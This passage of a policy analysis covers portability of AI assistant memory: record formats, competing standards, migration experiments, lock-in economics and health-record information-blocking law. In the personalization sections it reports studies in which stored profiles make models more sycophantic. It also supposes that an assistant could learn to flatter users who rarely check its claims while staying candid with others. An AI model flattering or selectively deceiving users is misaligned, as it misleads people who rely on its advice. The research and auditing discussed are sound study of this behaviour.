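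### The gluten entry as a record

As free text, the entry reads "User avoids gluten." A structured record could hold much more:

| Field | Content | Use to the next assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Avoids gluten because it makes them ill | Treats wheat as harmful, not as a dislike |
| Stated or inferred | Stated by the user | Gives it more weight than a guess |
| Source | Chat of March 2, with the user's own words | Can check the wording |
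| Date | Recorded March 2; confirmed June 4 | Can judge whether it is out of date |
| Confidence | High, because the user confirmed it | Need not ask again |
| Context of use | Food the user will eat | Can still recommend a wheat bakery for a friend |
| Correction history | "User now eats gluten", inferred May 20; user rejected it June 4 because the cake was for a friend | Has a reason not to repeat the mistake |

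Adding the SNOMED CT code for coeliac disease would make the entry easy for software to match, but it would also record a disease the user may not have. The user said "gluten makes me ill" and never mentioned a diagnosis.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, argues for several of the same fields. It also calls for a record of what each entry later influenced, which would show the provider where else to send a correction.

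Some developers already store what users say separately from what the system infers about them. The voice assistant in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) does this and updates an inferred attribute only after evidence from several sessions, so one request for a sponge-cake bakery would not be enough to change the diet recorded for the user.

### What "prefers short answers" leaves open

A complete record can still be ambiguous when it describes a style preference. *The AI Memory Portability Problem* illustrates Portable AI Memory, an open file format, with a typical entry: "User prefers concise, technical answers without excessive explanation". The record gives the entry's origin and dates, and marks it as a model's inference. But one model might cut its usual 600-word replies to 300 words, while another might cut its usual 150 words to 40. Both would have followed the preference, and the user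 may dislike both results.

Laboratories avoid this problem by naming the unit beside each number, but a preference such as "concise" has no unit. It also has no stated scope, and the user may want short answers about programming but every step of a recipe.

Assistants could also interpret the sample record's confidence score differently. The score is 0.92 and is meant to decay exponentially with time, but the record doesn't include a rate. After a year, the score would be 0.23 if it halves every six months, but 0.73 if it halves every three years, so one assistant might drop the preference while another kept following it.

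A better entry would include a measurable target, such as "under 120 words for factual questions, but full steps for recipes", and examples, such as two replies the user liked and two they found too long. The new provider could then compare its own replies with the examples.

Even with a single provider, assistants have trouble applying this kind of preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested agents that used the memory systems Mem0 and MemOS or a simple search of past conversations. These agents picked the user's preferred way of interacting about 50% of the time, no better than agents without memory. An earlier benchmark found that agents with such memory answered most questions about content preferences correctly. In one case, four memory stores all contained a user's objection to unprompted messages at work, but only one returned it to the assistant. The benchmark also found that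 agents applied preferences stated for one context in others, so a context field helps only if the assistant applies it.

### The competing proposals

The Data Transfer Initiative, whose founding partners include Apple, Google and Meta, began with a schema for conversations, which gives messages, their context and their metadata a common structure. In August 2024 Inflection AI became the first provider to use it, for exports from its assistant Pi. Inflection AI's *The Future of Pi* told users that they could keep the exported file or transfer it to another language model. The Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) listed import tools and a data model shared by several companies as the next steps. Its *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) still called progress inconsistent and very incomplete.

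That article also explains why the schema covers only part of the problem. Chat histories are stored in a known place in a fairly regular format. An AI agent's model of its user may also be spread across files, tool settings and permissions, and it is much less clear what a common format for all of these should contain.

Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* sets out five principles for what providers should offer:

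1. Users can download their personal data, or have it sent directly to another service, in a structured and documented format.
2. Transfers cover personal data, including data that customizes the service for the user, but not training data or model weights.
3. Tools follow an open technical specification, and services that receive data also let users send it.
4. Services communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
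5. Both parties to a direct transfer vet each other's security.

It is not entirely clear whether the second principle covers inferences. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, Riley (2025) defines personal data as what the user provides, the replies they receive and records of their activity, plus data from other sources that the service uses for personalization. A note the assistant wrote without being asked, such as "User now eats gluten", seems to fit the spirit of this definition, but Riley doesn't mention inferences by name. An adapter tuned to one user is harder to classify because the principle excludes model weights but includes personal data that customizes the service, and the adapter is both.

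The Human Context Protocol would keep the profile in a store that the user controls, and assistants would request what they need. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South et al., 2025) proposes keeping preferences in ordinary language, with access that users can limit or revoke. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server that gives an assistant tools to define how preferences are organized, search them and update them. An assistant planning dinner could search for food preferences without receiving anything about the user's job. The lab is developing the protocol as part of a collaboration with Consumer Reports, and the evidence of use so far is a working prototype.

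Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) came out of a workshop that the institute held in March with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services. It proposes a minimum standard with common fields for preferences, goals and facts, each with its origin, uncertainty and period of validity. The standard would separate what users declare from what models infer, and would define permissions and a log of who read or changed each entry. In one of the report's examples, all hypothetical, a pupil changes maths apps and lets the new one read only her maths progress. The report acknowledges that earlier personal data stores struggled, partly because people had to host them themselves, and it calls for pilots in schools and health care.

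Other developers have designed files that users can keep. The engineer Daniel Ginês created Portable AI Memory, a format that sorts entries into ten types, such as fact, preference and goal, and stores chats and embeddings separately. It comes with software that converts exports from the main assistants. But its *OpenAI / ChatGPT* documentation warns that OpenAI does not support the format and may change its own exports without notice, which could break the converter.

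The software company MacPaw published a similar format in July 2026. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) describes a folder of text files that can hold 15 kinds of record. Software that reads the folder must preserve fields it doesn't recognize, so passing a profile through a simpler assistant should not remove details.

The format also records deletions. If the user deletes "User now eats gluten", the folder identifies the deleted entry and what the system removed with it. An importing assistant applies deletions before it adds anything, so an old backup can't restore the entry. However, the deletion record identifies only that entry. If the assistant rereads the sponge-cake chat and writes a new note, the note will have a new identifier, so the deletion record won't block it.

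MacPaw has two software libraries that exchange these files without changing a byte, and uses the format in one of its products. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues write that adoption is unproven and the format does not yet have neutral governance.

Further proposals have appeared as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Minh (2026), in *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents*, specifies another portable file, and Ferro (2026), in *The ApertoMemory Format*, adds signatures and encryption. Anyone can submit such drafts, so the IETF does not necessarily endorse them. *memorywire* (2026) proposes common commands for the memory software that developers build into agents. It notes that developers now need a custom converter to switch between these products, and lose any field that the new product lacks.

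The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, has much wider support. It gives assistants a common way to call outside tools and data sources, so a user could connect two assistants to one memory server and correct the gluten note once for both. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) recommends a standard "memory server profile" so that every application would offer memory in the same way. Without one, the same search might return "avoids gluten" from one server and the full record above from another.

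| Proposal | Main backers | What it would standardize | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation schema | Data Transfer Initiative | The structure of exported chats | Exports from Inflection's Pi |
| Human Context Protocol | Stanford Digital Economy Lab and research partners | How assistants search and update preferences the user controls | A prototype |
| Portable AI Memory | Daniel Ginês | A file of typed memories | Converters, but no support from OpenAI |
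| Portable Memory | MacPaw | A folder of memories, changes and deletions | Two libraries and one MacPaw product |
| Memory over MCP | Anthropic introduced MCP; outside researchers propose the memory profile | A common connection to a memory server | Wide use of MCP, but not of a common memory profile |

The designs for memory entries overlap a good deal. Portable AI Memory, MacPaw's format and Stanford's report all include fields for an entry's origin, dates and some measure of confidence. Large providers could probably agree on these fields quickly if they wanted to. Zep, which sells memory software, doubts they want to, because they see memory as a competitive advantage.

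### Whether language models make standards unnecessary

The Data Transfer Initiative wrote in 2025 that if AI services can import data in any format and interpret it, the challenge of agreeing on a shared data model disappears.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Fifteen people downloaded their own data from services including Amazon and Google, removed identifying details and gave the result to an AI agent. The data had no common schema. The agent was given a list that mixed items the person later bought with 40 other products, and had to pick out the purchases. With Amazon data alone, its top five included a real purchase in 86.6% of 351 tests. Adding Google data raised this to 90.0%. The gain is modest, but the agent did use files that nobody had designed to work together.

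Auditing or correcting a profile requires more from the data than predicting a purchase does. A model that reads "User avoids gluten" can guess whether the user said so, but it can't recover the source if the old provider left it out. An auditor comparing how many health inferences two assistants store needs both providers to define "inferred" the same way. A language model could label the entries, but its labels would be approximate, as they were for the sensitive notes in Dash and colleagues' study. To correct an entry in several services, the user also needs an identifier that links its copies.

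Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so the models could not know them from training. Each model stored the histories once as free notes and once in a fixed schema of subject, relation and value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other model's.

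| Share of questions answered correctly | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed schema | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When profiles used the schema, changing which model wrote them hardly affected the results. With free notes, Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's. The average change was small, so reporting only the average would have hidden a 13-point loss for users moving from Llama to Qwen.

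The notes' main weakness was missing information. About 80% of their shortfall arose when the model wrote them, and rewriting them in the new reader's style did not help. The models could read each other's prose but couldn't recover facts the writer had left out. A fixed schema helps because it prompts the writer to record each item.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the schema. Goyal and Ray designed it for the kinds of fact in the histories, and the models searched the schema and the notes differently. A schema with no place for "the cake was for a friend" would lose that fact every time. Larger models might also write better notes.

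Exports should therefore include the original chats if the user wants to move them. When Goyal and Ray gave the models the full histories, Llama answered 71% of the questions and Qwen 91%, far more than from notes. They also tried to repair the inherited notes until they worked at least 90% as well as notes the new model had written itself. This never succeeded without the original history. When the history was available, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories, while Llama hit its output limit every time.

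Language models reduce what a standard has to cover, since any assistant can read claims about the user in ordinary prose. The standard still needs to define how to record each claim's identifier, origin, dates, scope and corrections, because a model can't reliably reconstruct them.

### Moving embeddings and adapters

Users have little reason to move embeddings, the vectors an assistant uses to search old chats. Two embedding models can produce vectors of the same length whose numbers mean different things. Goyal and Ray replaced one version of an embedding model with the next, which also produces vectors of 1,024 numbers. Rebuilding the whole index with the new version raised the share of correct answers from 42.6% to 54.5%. When they rebuilt only half of it, the share reached 47.5%, and the software gave no error because all the vectors were the right length.

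The remedy is to recompute the vectors from the text, which worked in every case and cost about 1.3 cents per history. MacPaw's format takes this approach. It treats the text as the portable part, and each new system computes its own vectors.

Translating vectors directly is possible to some extent. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. At best, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with those the second model would have produced. The researchers also showed that an outsider with only the vectors could use this technique to learn about the underlying documents. Leaving vectors out of an export therefore avoids a privacy risk, and the user loses almost nothing as long as the export includes the text.

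Adapters, the small sets of weights tuned to one user, are harder to replace because the information in them may not be able to be expressed as text. Most also don't fit another model. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584, so an adapter for one has the wrong dimensions for the other. Even if the dimensions match, separately trained models use the numbers differently.

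Adapters are easier to move to a newer version of the same model. In 2024 Rana Muhammad Shahroz Khan and colleagues added adapters made for an older version directly to an updated one, and found that they performed about as well as newly trained adapters. This helps a provider that updates its own model, but it doesn't help a user who switches to another provider.

That same year, Runqian Wang and colleagues introduced Trans-LoRA, a method for transferring adapters between different models. The old model and its adapter answer invented questions, and a new adapter is trained on the answers. The new adapters did at least as well as the old ones, even when the transfer was between Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. But the tests used tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming, rather than one person's tastes. For a personal adapter, the method could also copy the gluten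 mistake unnoticed, and the old provider would have to run its model to help a competitor.

A simpler option is to export the user's chats, ratings and choices between replies that the adapter learned from, along with any corrections. The user can remove the sponge-cake chat before the new provider trains its own adapter or preference vector on them. The old provider does not have to reveal any weights.

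## How lock-in affects accountability for harmful personalization

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he has a gift for picking stocks, and it saves the entry "User is a skilled investor". A year later he asks whether to put his savings into one company. A good adviser would warn him about the risk, but an assistant that reads that entry before it answers may praise his judgement instead. He could inspect, correct or export the entry, but he likes the answer, so he has no reason to look.

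Researchers call this *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction.

### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

Some of the largest effects on sycophancy come from real conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 students in the United States, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which, according to a Reddit forum, the person asking was in the wrong. When the models also received a memory profile distilled from a student's chats, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. When they received the chats themselves instead, it rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize,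 which may explain much of the difference. For GPT 5.1, the share did not change significantly with either the profile or the chats.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and recorded whether the user's claim in each one deserved it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

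Stored beliefs can also distort answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. On questions of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. In the three systems whose errors the researchers broke down, about 61% of mistakes came after the system had found the relevant memory, so better search would not have prevented them.

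The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Of the 18 models tested, the median failed more than 97% of the sycophancy cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers searched for cases that trip models up and counted a case as failed if one reply in three was bad.

Other experiments found no effect, or the opposite one. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen personas. The models generally became more emotionally validating, but when giving personal advice, they challenged the user's view of the problem more often than they did without a persona. On moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the personas did not change how much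 blame the models assigned to the user. The personas also had no systematic effect on factual questions, but in debates they made the models abandon their positions more easily.

Differences between the experiments could explain this conflict. Kelley and Riedl's personas were unrelated to the question, and the models had no instruction to use them. Mismatched profiles also had little effect in the Meta test. Memory seems to increase flattery most when the profile fits the question and the provider tells the model to personalize. Providers control that instruction, so they can probably reduce flattery without removing memory.

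Personalization's effects on people are harder to establish than its effects on replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The trial was short compared with the years over which a user model can build up.

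### Stereotypes and weak points

A profile can also lead a model to treat a person as a typical member of a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a demographic profile and then added statements such as "this user strongly values family", as a memory feature might. The rate of stereotyped sameness in its answers rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This was a preliminary test of one model, and the added statements correlate with demographics.

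In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding user profiles significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models understood emotional situations, nearly always for the worse. Several of the better models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers. The size of such gaps is uncertain because *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that they depend on how the model learns about the user, for instance from a name or an explicit statement.

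There is less evidence that assistants exploit what they know about a user's weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues cite one experiment in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when it matched them to people's psychological profiles, and another in which tailoring political arguments had only a small effect. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companion apps that use the relationship to pressure users, and argues that their makers are well placed to exploit emotional needs for money.

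### Allegations in court

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that several features of ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it, including its memory, which accumulated intimate details about him. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more lawsuits filed that month also named persistent memory among the features that allegedly harmed users.

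In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself after long conversations in which, the estate alleges, ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he used ChatGPT's memory feature, which carried the delusions from one chat to the next.

No court had ruled on the role of memory in these cases by the end of 2025. The claims are allegations, and it will be difficult to separate the effect of memory from the effects of the model's general agreeableness or of one very long chat.

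### How much harm a user will tolerate

Lock-in matters here because a user who could easily leave would have less reason to put up with an assistant that works against them. Let m be the monthly value to a user of the context an assistant has accumulated, and f the share of that value that survives a move. Moving costs the user (1 − f)m a month, so they will tolerate an assistant that is worse than its rival by up to

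(1 − f)m.

Suppose an investor would pay $10 a month for what his assistant knows about him, and 60% of that value would survive a move to another assistant. He will put up with a loss of up to (1 − 0.6) × $10 = $4 a month before he switches. If the assistant starts steering him towards shops that cost him an extra $3 a month, he stays. If better export tools raise the share that survives to 80%, his limit falls to $2 and he leaves.

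The model assumes that he notices the $3, knows how good the rival is, and can predict how much of his profile will survive the move. It also leaves out the hours he would spend reviewing and moving the profile. The share R from the migration test is a rough estimate of f, but it gives every fact equal weight, even though a note about gluten may be worth more than ten notes about films.

The formula overstates lock-in for patient users because a new assistant also learns about them. If the $4 monthly loss shrinks steadily to zero over six months, moving costs $12 in total. After three months, avoiding the $3 monthly overcharge has made up for the loss so far. Someone who judges the new assistant by its first week will still go back to the old one.

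*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls AI memory the most potent form of lock-in so far, but offers no data. It suggests useful measurements, such as how long a user takes to reach the same performance on a new platform. The value m probably grows with use. If so, users with the longest histories, whose assistants have the most material to flatter or exploit them with, also lose the most by leaving.

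Emotional attachment also makes switching assistants harder, and a better export cannot change that. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts, a survey and 13 interviews to study people in close relationships with chatbots. Model updates could disrupt a companion's behaviour, and some people then recreated the companion on another platform. Even strongly attached users therefore sometimes move, but these users were trying to preserve a personality, which an independent adviser might have questioned.

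### Exit, voice and phone numbers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers of a declining service can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company takes complaints more seriously when it knows that the customer could leave. But the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the company then loses its best critics. Portability could therefore push a company to improve its assistant for fear of losing users, or it could leave the least critical users behind with nobody to complain on their behalf.

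Paul Klemperer, Joseph Farrell and other economists who study switching costs have described how companies offer new customers good terms, then exploit them once leaving has become expensive. Competition for new customers can offset some of the later harm, so economists can't tell from theory alone whether lock-in leaves customers worse off overall.

Researchers have tested the effects of lock-in by studying phone numbers. Until May 1993, an American business had to give up its toll-free number if it changed carriers. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices after regulators made the numbers portable. American mobile numbers became portable in 2003, and Minjung Park estimated in 2011 that prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes and about 7% on those with the most. Sean Lyons compared countries in 2006 and found lower prices and more switching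 where transferring a number took five days or less, but not where it took longer. OpenAI may take seven days to prepare an archive, which is slow compared with the transfers that had these effects.

The comparison with assistants has two weaknesses. A phone number transfers completely, so f is 1, whereas part of a user model stays behind. Customers can also see a high price on a bill, but the investor may mistake flattery for good service. The phone evidence supports portability as a check on faults that users can recognize, but it offers little guidance on hidden ones.

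### Who gained when simulated profiles moved

Simulations of recommendation services can separate the benefit of having an alternative service from the benefit of taking a profile to it. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie and Canel, 2025) modelled film viewers who could leave a general service for one specializing in horror, and varied whether profiles moved with the viewer and whether the old service kept a copy.

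For horror fans, the average match between recommendations and tastes rose from 0.25 to between 0.50 and 0.53 under all four combinations, so moving the profile made little difference to them. It mattered more to the makers of horror films, who received 68 clicks with only the general service, fewer than 300 with a specialist service but no profile transfers, and 550 or 660 when profiles moved.

The later simulation by Buhayh and colleagues covered three datasets and three algorithms. Users with minority tastes gained from a specialist service in nearly every combination, and generally gained most when profiles did not move. With one algorithm, recommendations for fans of platform games improved by 192% without transfers and by 22% to 28% with them. Buhayh and colleagues' explanation is that mainstream users who tried the specialist service brought irrelevant histories, which made its recommendations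 less focused. Mainstream users' largest loss, 26%, came when users took their profiles along and the old service deleted its copy.

The simulation is weak evidence against portable profiles for assistants, because its services learned each person's tastes partly from everyone else's histories, whereas an assistant mainly reads notes about one user. The more relevant finding is that a better alternative helped even people who brought no data with them. Being able to switch assistants is of little use if they all flatter their users.

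### From a bad answer to a remedy

Holding a provider responsible requires four steps, and failure at any one of them can end the attempt.

| Step | What usually prevents it | What portability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The user likes the answer, or the effect builds slowly | An easy second opinion from another assistant |
| Trace it to an entry or inference | Nobody recorded what the model had in context | A copy of the stored text, if the export includes it |
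| Show who created the entry | The entry has no source or date | Provenance, if it travels with the entry |
| Obtain a remedy | The provider refuses, or the loss is too small to sue over | The option to leave, but no compensation |

If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one harm in 16 would lead to a remedy. Making one step always succeed would raise that only to one in eight, so a right to export cannot achieve much alone.

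Harmful personalization is difficult to notice because one agreeable reply is harmless. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that evaluators have to follow both the assistant's replies and the user's behaviour over time. They should ask whether the assistant repeatedly accepts the user's interpretation without good reason, or uses concerns disclosed earlier to narrow the user's choices. The investor sees only the answers he received. To learn how his profile affected them, he would have to ask the same question with memory switched off.

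Tracing a harm to personalization depends on records that the provider holds. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe a customer who disputes a decision but has no records to match the archived conversations the company cites. Their argument is theoretical, but the Adams lawsuit similarly alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history of the son's chats. An audit log would help if someone outside the company could obtain it.

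Even a complete record can mislead readers about where an entry came from. Jarin and colleagues point out that people paste emails and documents into chats, and that a word such as "remember" in the pasted text may cause the assistant to save something. The log would then show the request in the user's own message, although somebody else wrote it. Agents that edit their own instructions complicate this further. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) distinguishes systems that only read from memory from those that write a user's claim into a lasting profile or skill. In the second kind, "User is a skilled investor" could start as polite agreement in one chat and become a rule for every later one.

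### Who answers for an inherited error

Moving a profile can add a second provider to a dispute over harmful personalization. Suppose a user pastes ChatGPT's mistaken note "User now eats gluten" into Gemini, which then recommends a wheat bakery. OpenAI can truthfully reply that it did not recommend the bakery, and Google can truthfully reply that the user supplied the information.

Under European regulators' 2017 guidelines on portability, a company that sends data at a user's request is not responsible for what the recipient does with the data. The recipient becomes responsible for its own use. The user can therefore require Google to correct the entry, but may struggle to show who caused the harm, especially after deleting the old account. When moving, it is worth keeping an offline copy of the old archive, because it may be the only evidence that the first assistant made the inference.

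A fair rule would divide responsibility by what each company could have prevented. The old provider should be responsible for exporting an inference without labeling it as an inference. The new provider should be responsible for acting on an unconfirmed entry when a mistake could cause serious harm, such as suggesting food that makes the user ill. The new provider should also keep the exact text of the import, with its date, for as long as it uses the entries. Otherwise, it could later claim that the user had stated something the old provider only inferred.

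### Objections to relying on portability

Many users will never inspect a profile or switch assistants. In most markets, a careful minority can protect everyone else, because a company that sells the same product to all its customers must make it good enough for the fussiest. Personalization weakens that protection because an assistant could learn which users check its claims and be candid with them while flattering the others. No evidence cited here shows a provider doing this deliberately, but a system trained to please each user might learn to do it unintentionally. Auditors would therefore need to test accounts with many different histories, including those of users who rarely question the assistant.

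Portability could also strengthen the largest companies. Google can already combine imported chats with a user's Search and YouTube history, which a small rival can't do. In 2006, Mengze Shi and colleagues argued, using Hong Kong's mobile market, that letting customers keep their phone numbers when they switch can favour big networks if calls within a network are cheaper. For connected products, the EU Data Act bars the Digital Markets Act's gatekeepers from receiving data under its sharing right. A similar ban for assistants would also stop users who prefer Gemini from moving to it. Requiring every company that imports profiles to export them equally well would restrict users less, though it would not remove Google's advantage.

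A third difficulty is that moving a profile can also move the harm it causes. Let h be the monthly harm from the profile, so that staying is worth m − h. If a move preserves the same share f of the useful and the harmful content, the new assistant's context is worth f(m − h). With m = $10, h = $3 and f = 0.8, staying is worth $7 and moving is worth $5.60. Under that assumption, better portability never makes leaving worthwhile unless the profile does more harm than good, and then the user is better off moving none of it.

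Once the investor removes the harmful entry, the context is worth $10 if he stays and $8 if he moves to the new assistant. Correction is therefore the better remedy for a bad entry, while leaving is better when the provider misuses good entries.

Removing entries can reduce flattery, but those entries may be accurate and useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues kept only the memories most similar to the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues found that telling a model to be cautious with memory helped when memory conflicted with the evidence but made personalized answers worse. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally lowered its accuracy.

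Direct testing avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on users noticing anything. A regulator could put the same questions to an assistant with and without a profile, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and limit how much the profile may increase inappropriate agreement. The near-zero increase for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a strict limit is achievable. Tests with people could look for covert steering. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) provides a possible design. It randomly assigned 1,035 participants to assistants that varied in personalization and in whether a hidden incentive was harmful or benign. Regulators would also need to test real, donated accounts, which are much easier to collect when users can export them.

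Liability law is suited to severe injuries. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it covers medically established psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, so companies gain less from keeping poor records. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the investor. Lawsuits can also end without establishing what happened. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a companion app, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

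Regulators should put direct testing first for flattery, because users are badly placed to detect when an assistant is flattering them. Portability is more useful for harms that users can see but would never sue over, such as poor recommendations that cost them a few dollars a month.

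## Stopping providers from obstructing access and transfer

A provider that is about to lose a user has reasons to make leaving difficult. It can take a week to prepare an export, leave out the most useful file, or refuse a transfer on security grounds. Each can also happen innocently, so a regulator needs a way to identify deliberate obstruction.

Congress faced the same problem with medical records. Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) lists barriers that remained after hospitals had bought electronic systems, including restrictive contracts, proprietary interfaces, excessive fees and strategic delays. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned all of them as *information blocking* and left the Department of Health and Human Services to define the exceptions.

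### What the ban covers

A practice counts as information blocking if it is likely to stop people from getting, sharing or using electronic health records, or to hinder or seriously discourage them, unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it. Because interference only has to be likely, a regulator doesn't need to find a patient who went without a record. Routine office procedures can also qualify. Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, warns doctors about holding lab results until a physician signs them and sending every request to a fax machine.

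For the first 18 months, the ban applied only to a core list of data. Since October 2022 it has applied to essentially all the electronic information a provider uses to make decisions about a patient, so a hospital can't release a coeliac diagnosis and withhold the biopsy report.

The ban binds three kinds of organization, and what they must have known differs:

| Who | What they must have known | What they risk |
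|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, doctors and other care providers | That the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere | Lower Medicare payments and a public listing |
| Developers of certified record software | They knew, or should have known, that it was likely to interfere | Up to $1 million per violation, and loss of certification |
| Health information networks and exchanges | The same as developers | Up to $1 million per violation |

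A clinic that insists on fax because its staff think the law requires it probably has a defence under the standard for care providers. A software maker whose update cuts off every patient app for a month can't use that defence, because it should have foreseen the result.

Care providers that block information face Medicare penalties instead of fines. A hospital loses three quarters of that year's standard increase in its Medicare rates, so a rise of 3% becomes 0.75%. A clinician gets a zero in one category of Medicare's quality score. Groups of providers in Medicare's shared savings program can lose their place in it for at least a year.

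### The exceptions

Some refusals protect patients, so the rules include exceptions. Alston & Bird lists ten, and these eight have the closest parallels among assistants:

| Exception | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withholding a record when the law requires consent and the patient has not given it | The refusal follows the privacy law that applies |
| Security | Blocking a request that endangers the system | The measure fits a specific risk and treats everyone alike |
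| Infeasibility | Declining a request that the organization cannot meet | It gives written reasons within ten business days |
| Manner | Supplying the data in a different way from the one requested | It does so without unnecessary delay |
| Fees | Recovering costs, with a reasonable profit | Patients' own electronic access is free, and so is a standard export for switching software |
| Licensing | Charging royalties for interface technology | Negotiations start within ten business days |
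| Preventing harm | Withholding information that could endanger someone | The organization reasonably believes that withholding it will reduce the danger |
| Performance | Taking a system offline for maintenance | The outage lasts no longer than necessary |

The other two exceptions concern reproductive care and exchange through TEFCA, the national network. An organization that fails to meet an exception has not automatically broken the law, because investigators consider all the circumstances. This flexibility protects organizations that make honest mistakes, but an organization can't always tell in advance whether its conduct is legal.

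ONC, the health department's office for record software, narrowed some of the gaps with guidance in December 2025. For example, a company that releases records only in return for a share of the recipient's revenue generally can't rely on the fees exception. Anyone who offers an alternative format under the manner exception must deliver it promptly.

### Ten years without a public penalty

| Date | Step |
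|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress passes the ban |
| April 2021 | ONC's rules take effect, and it begins counting complaints |
| September 2023 | The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) can fine developers and networks, but only for conduct from then on |
| July 2024 | The health department finalizes the payment losses for care providers |
| September 2025 | OIG and ONC promise more staff and money for enforcement |
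| February 2026 | ONC announces its first notices to software developers |
| October 2026 | ONC postpones changes to the exceptions |

OIG and ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) promised "decisive action", and the first visible result was the notices of February 2026, which concerned possible information blocking and the performance of developers' interfaces. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said at a conference that a developer can first dispute a notice and then agree on a plan to fix the problem (Healthcare Dive, 2026). ONC would withdraw certification only if the developer neglected the plan.

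Fines follow a separate process, in which OIG selects a complaint, investigates, discusses its findings with the company and sends a demand, which the company can appeal. Compliance Today (2026) noted in March that OIG had not publicly announced any enforcement action. HHS-OIG's *Information Blocking* (2026), updated in late May, describes the process but mentions no completed case. No penalty for information blocking appears to have become public by early December 2026, though OIG may have unannounced investigations under way.

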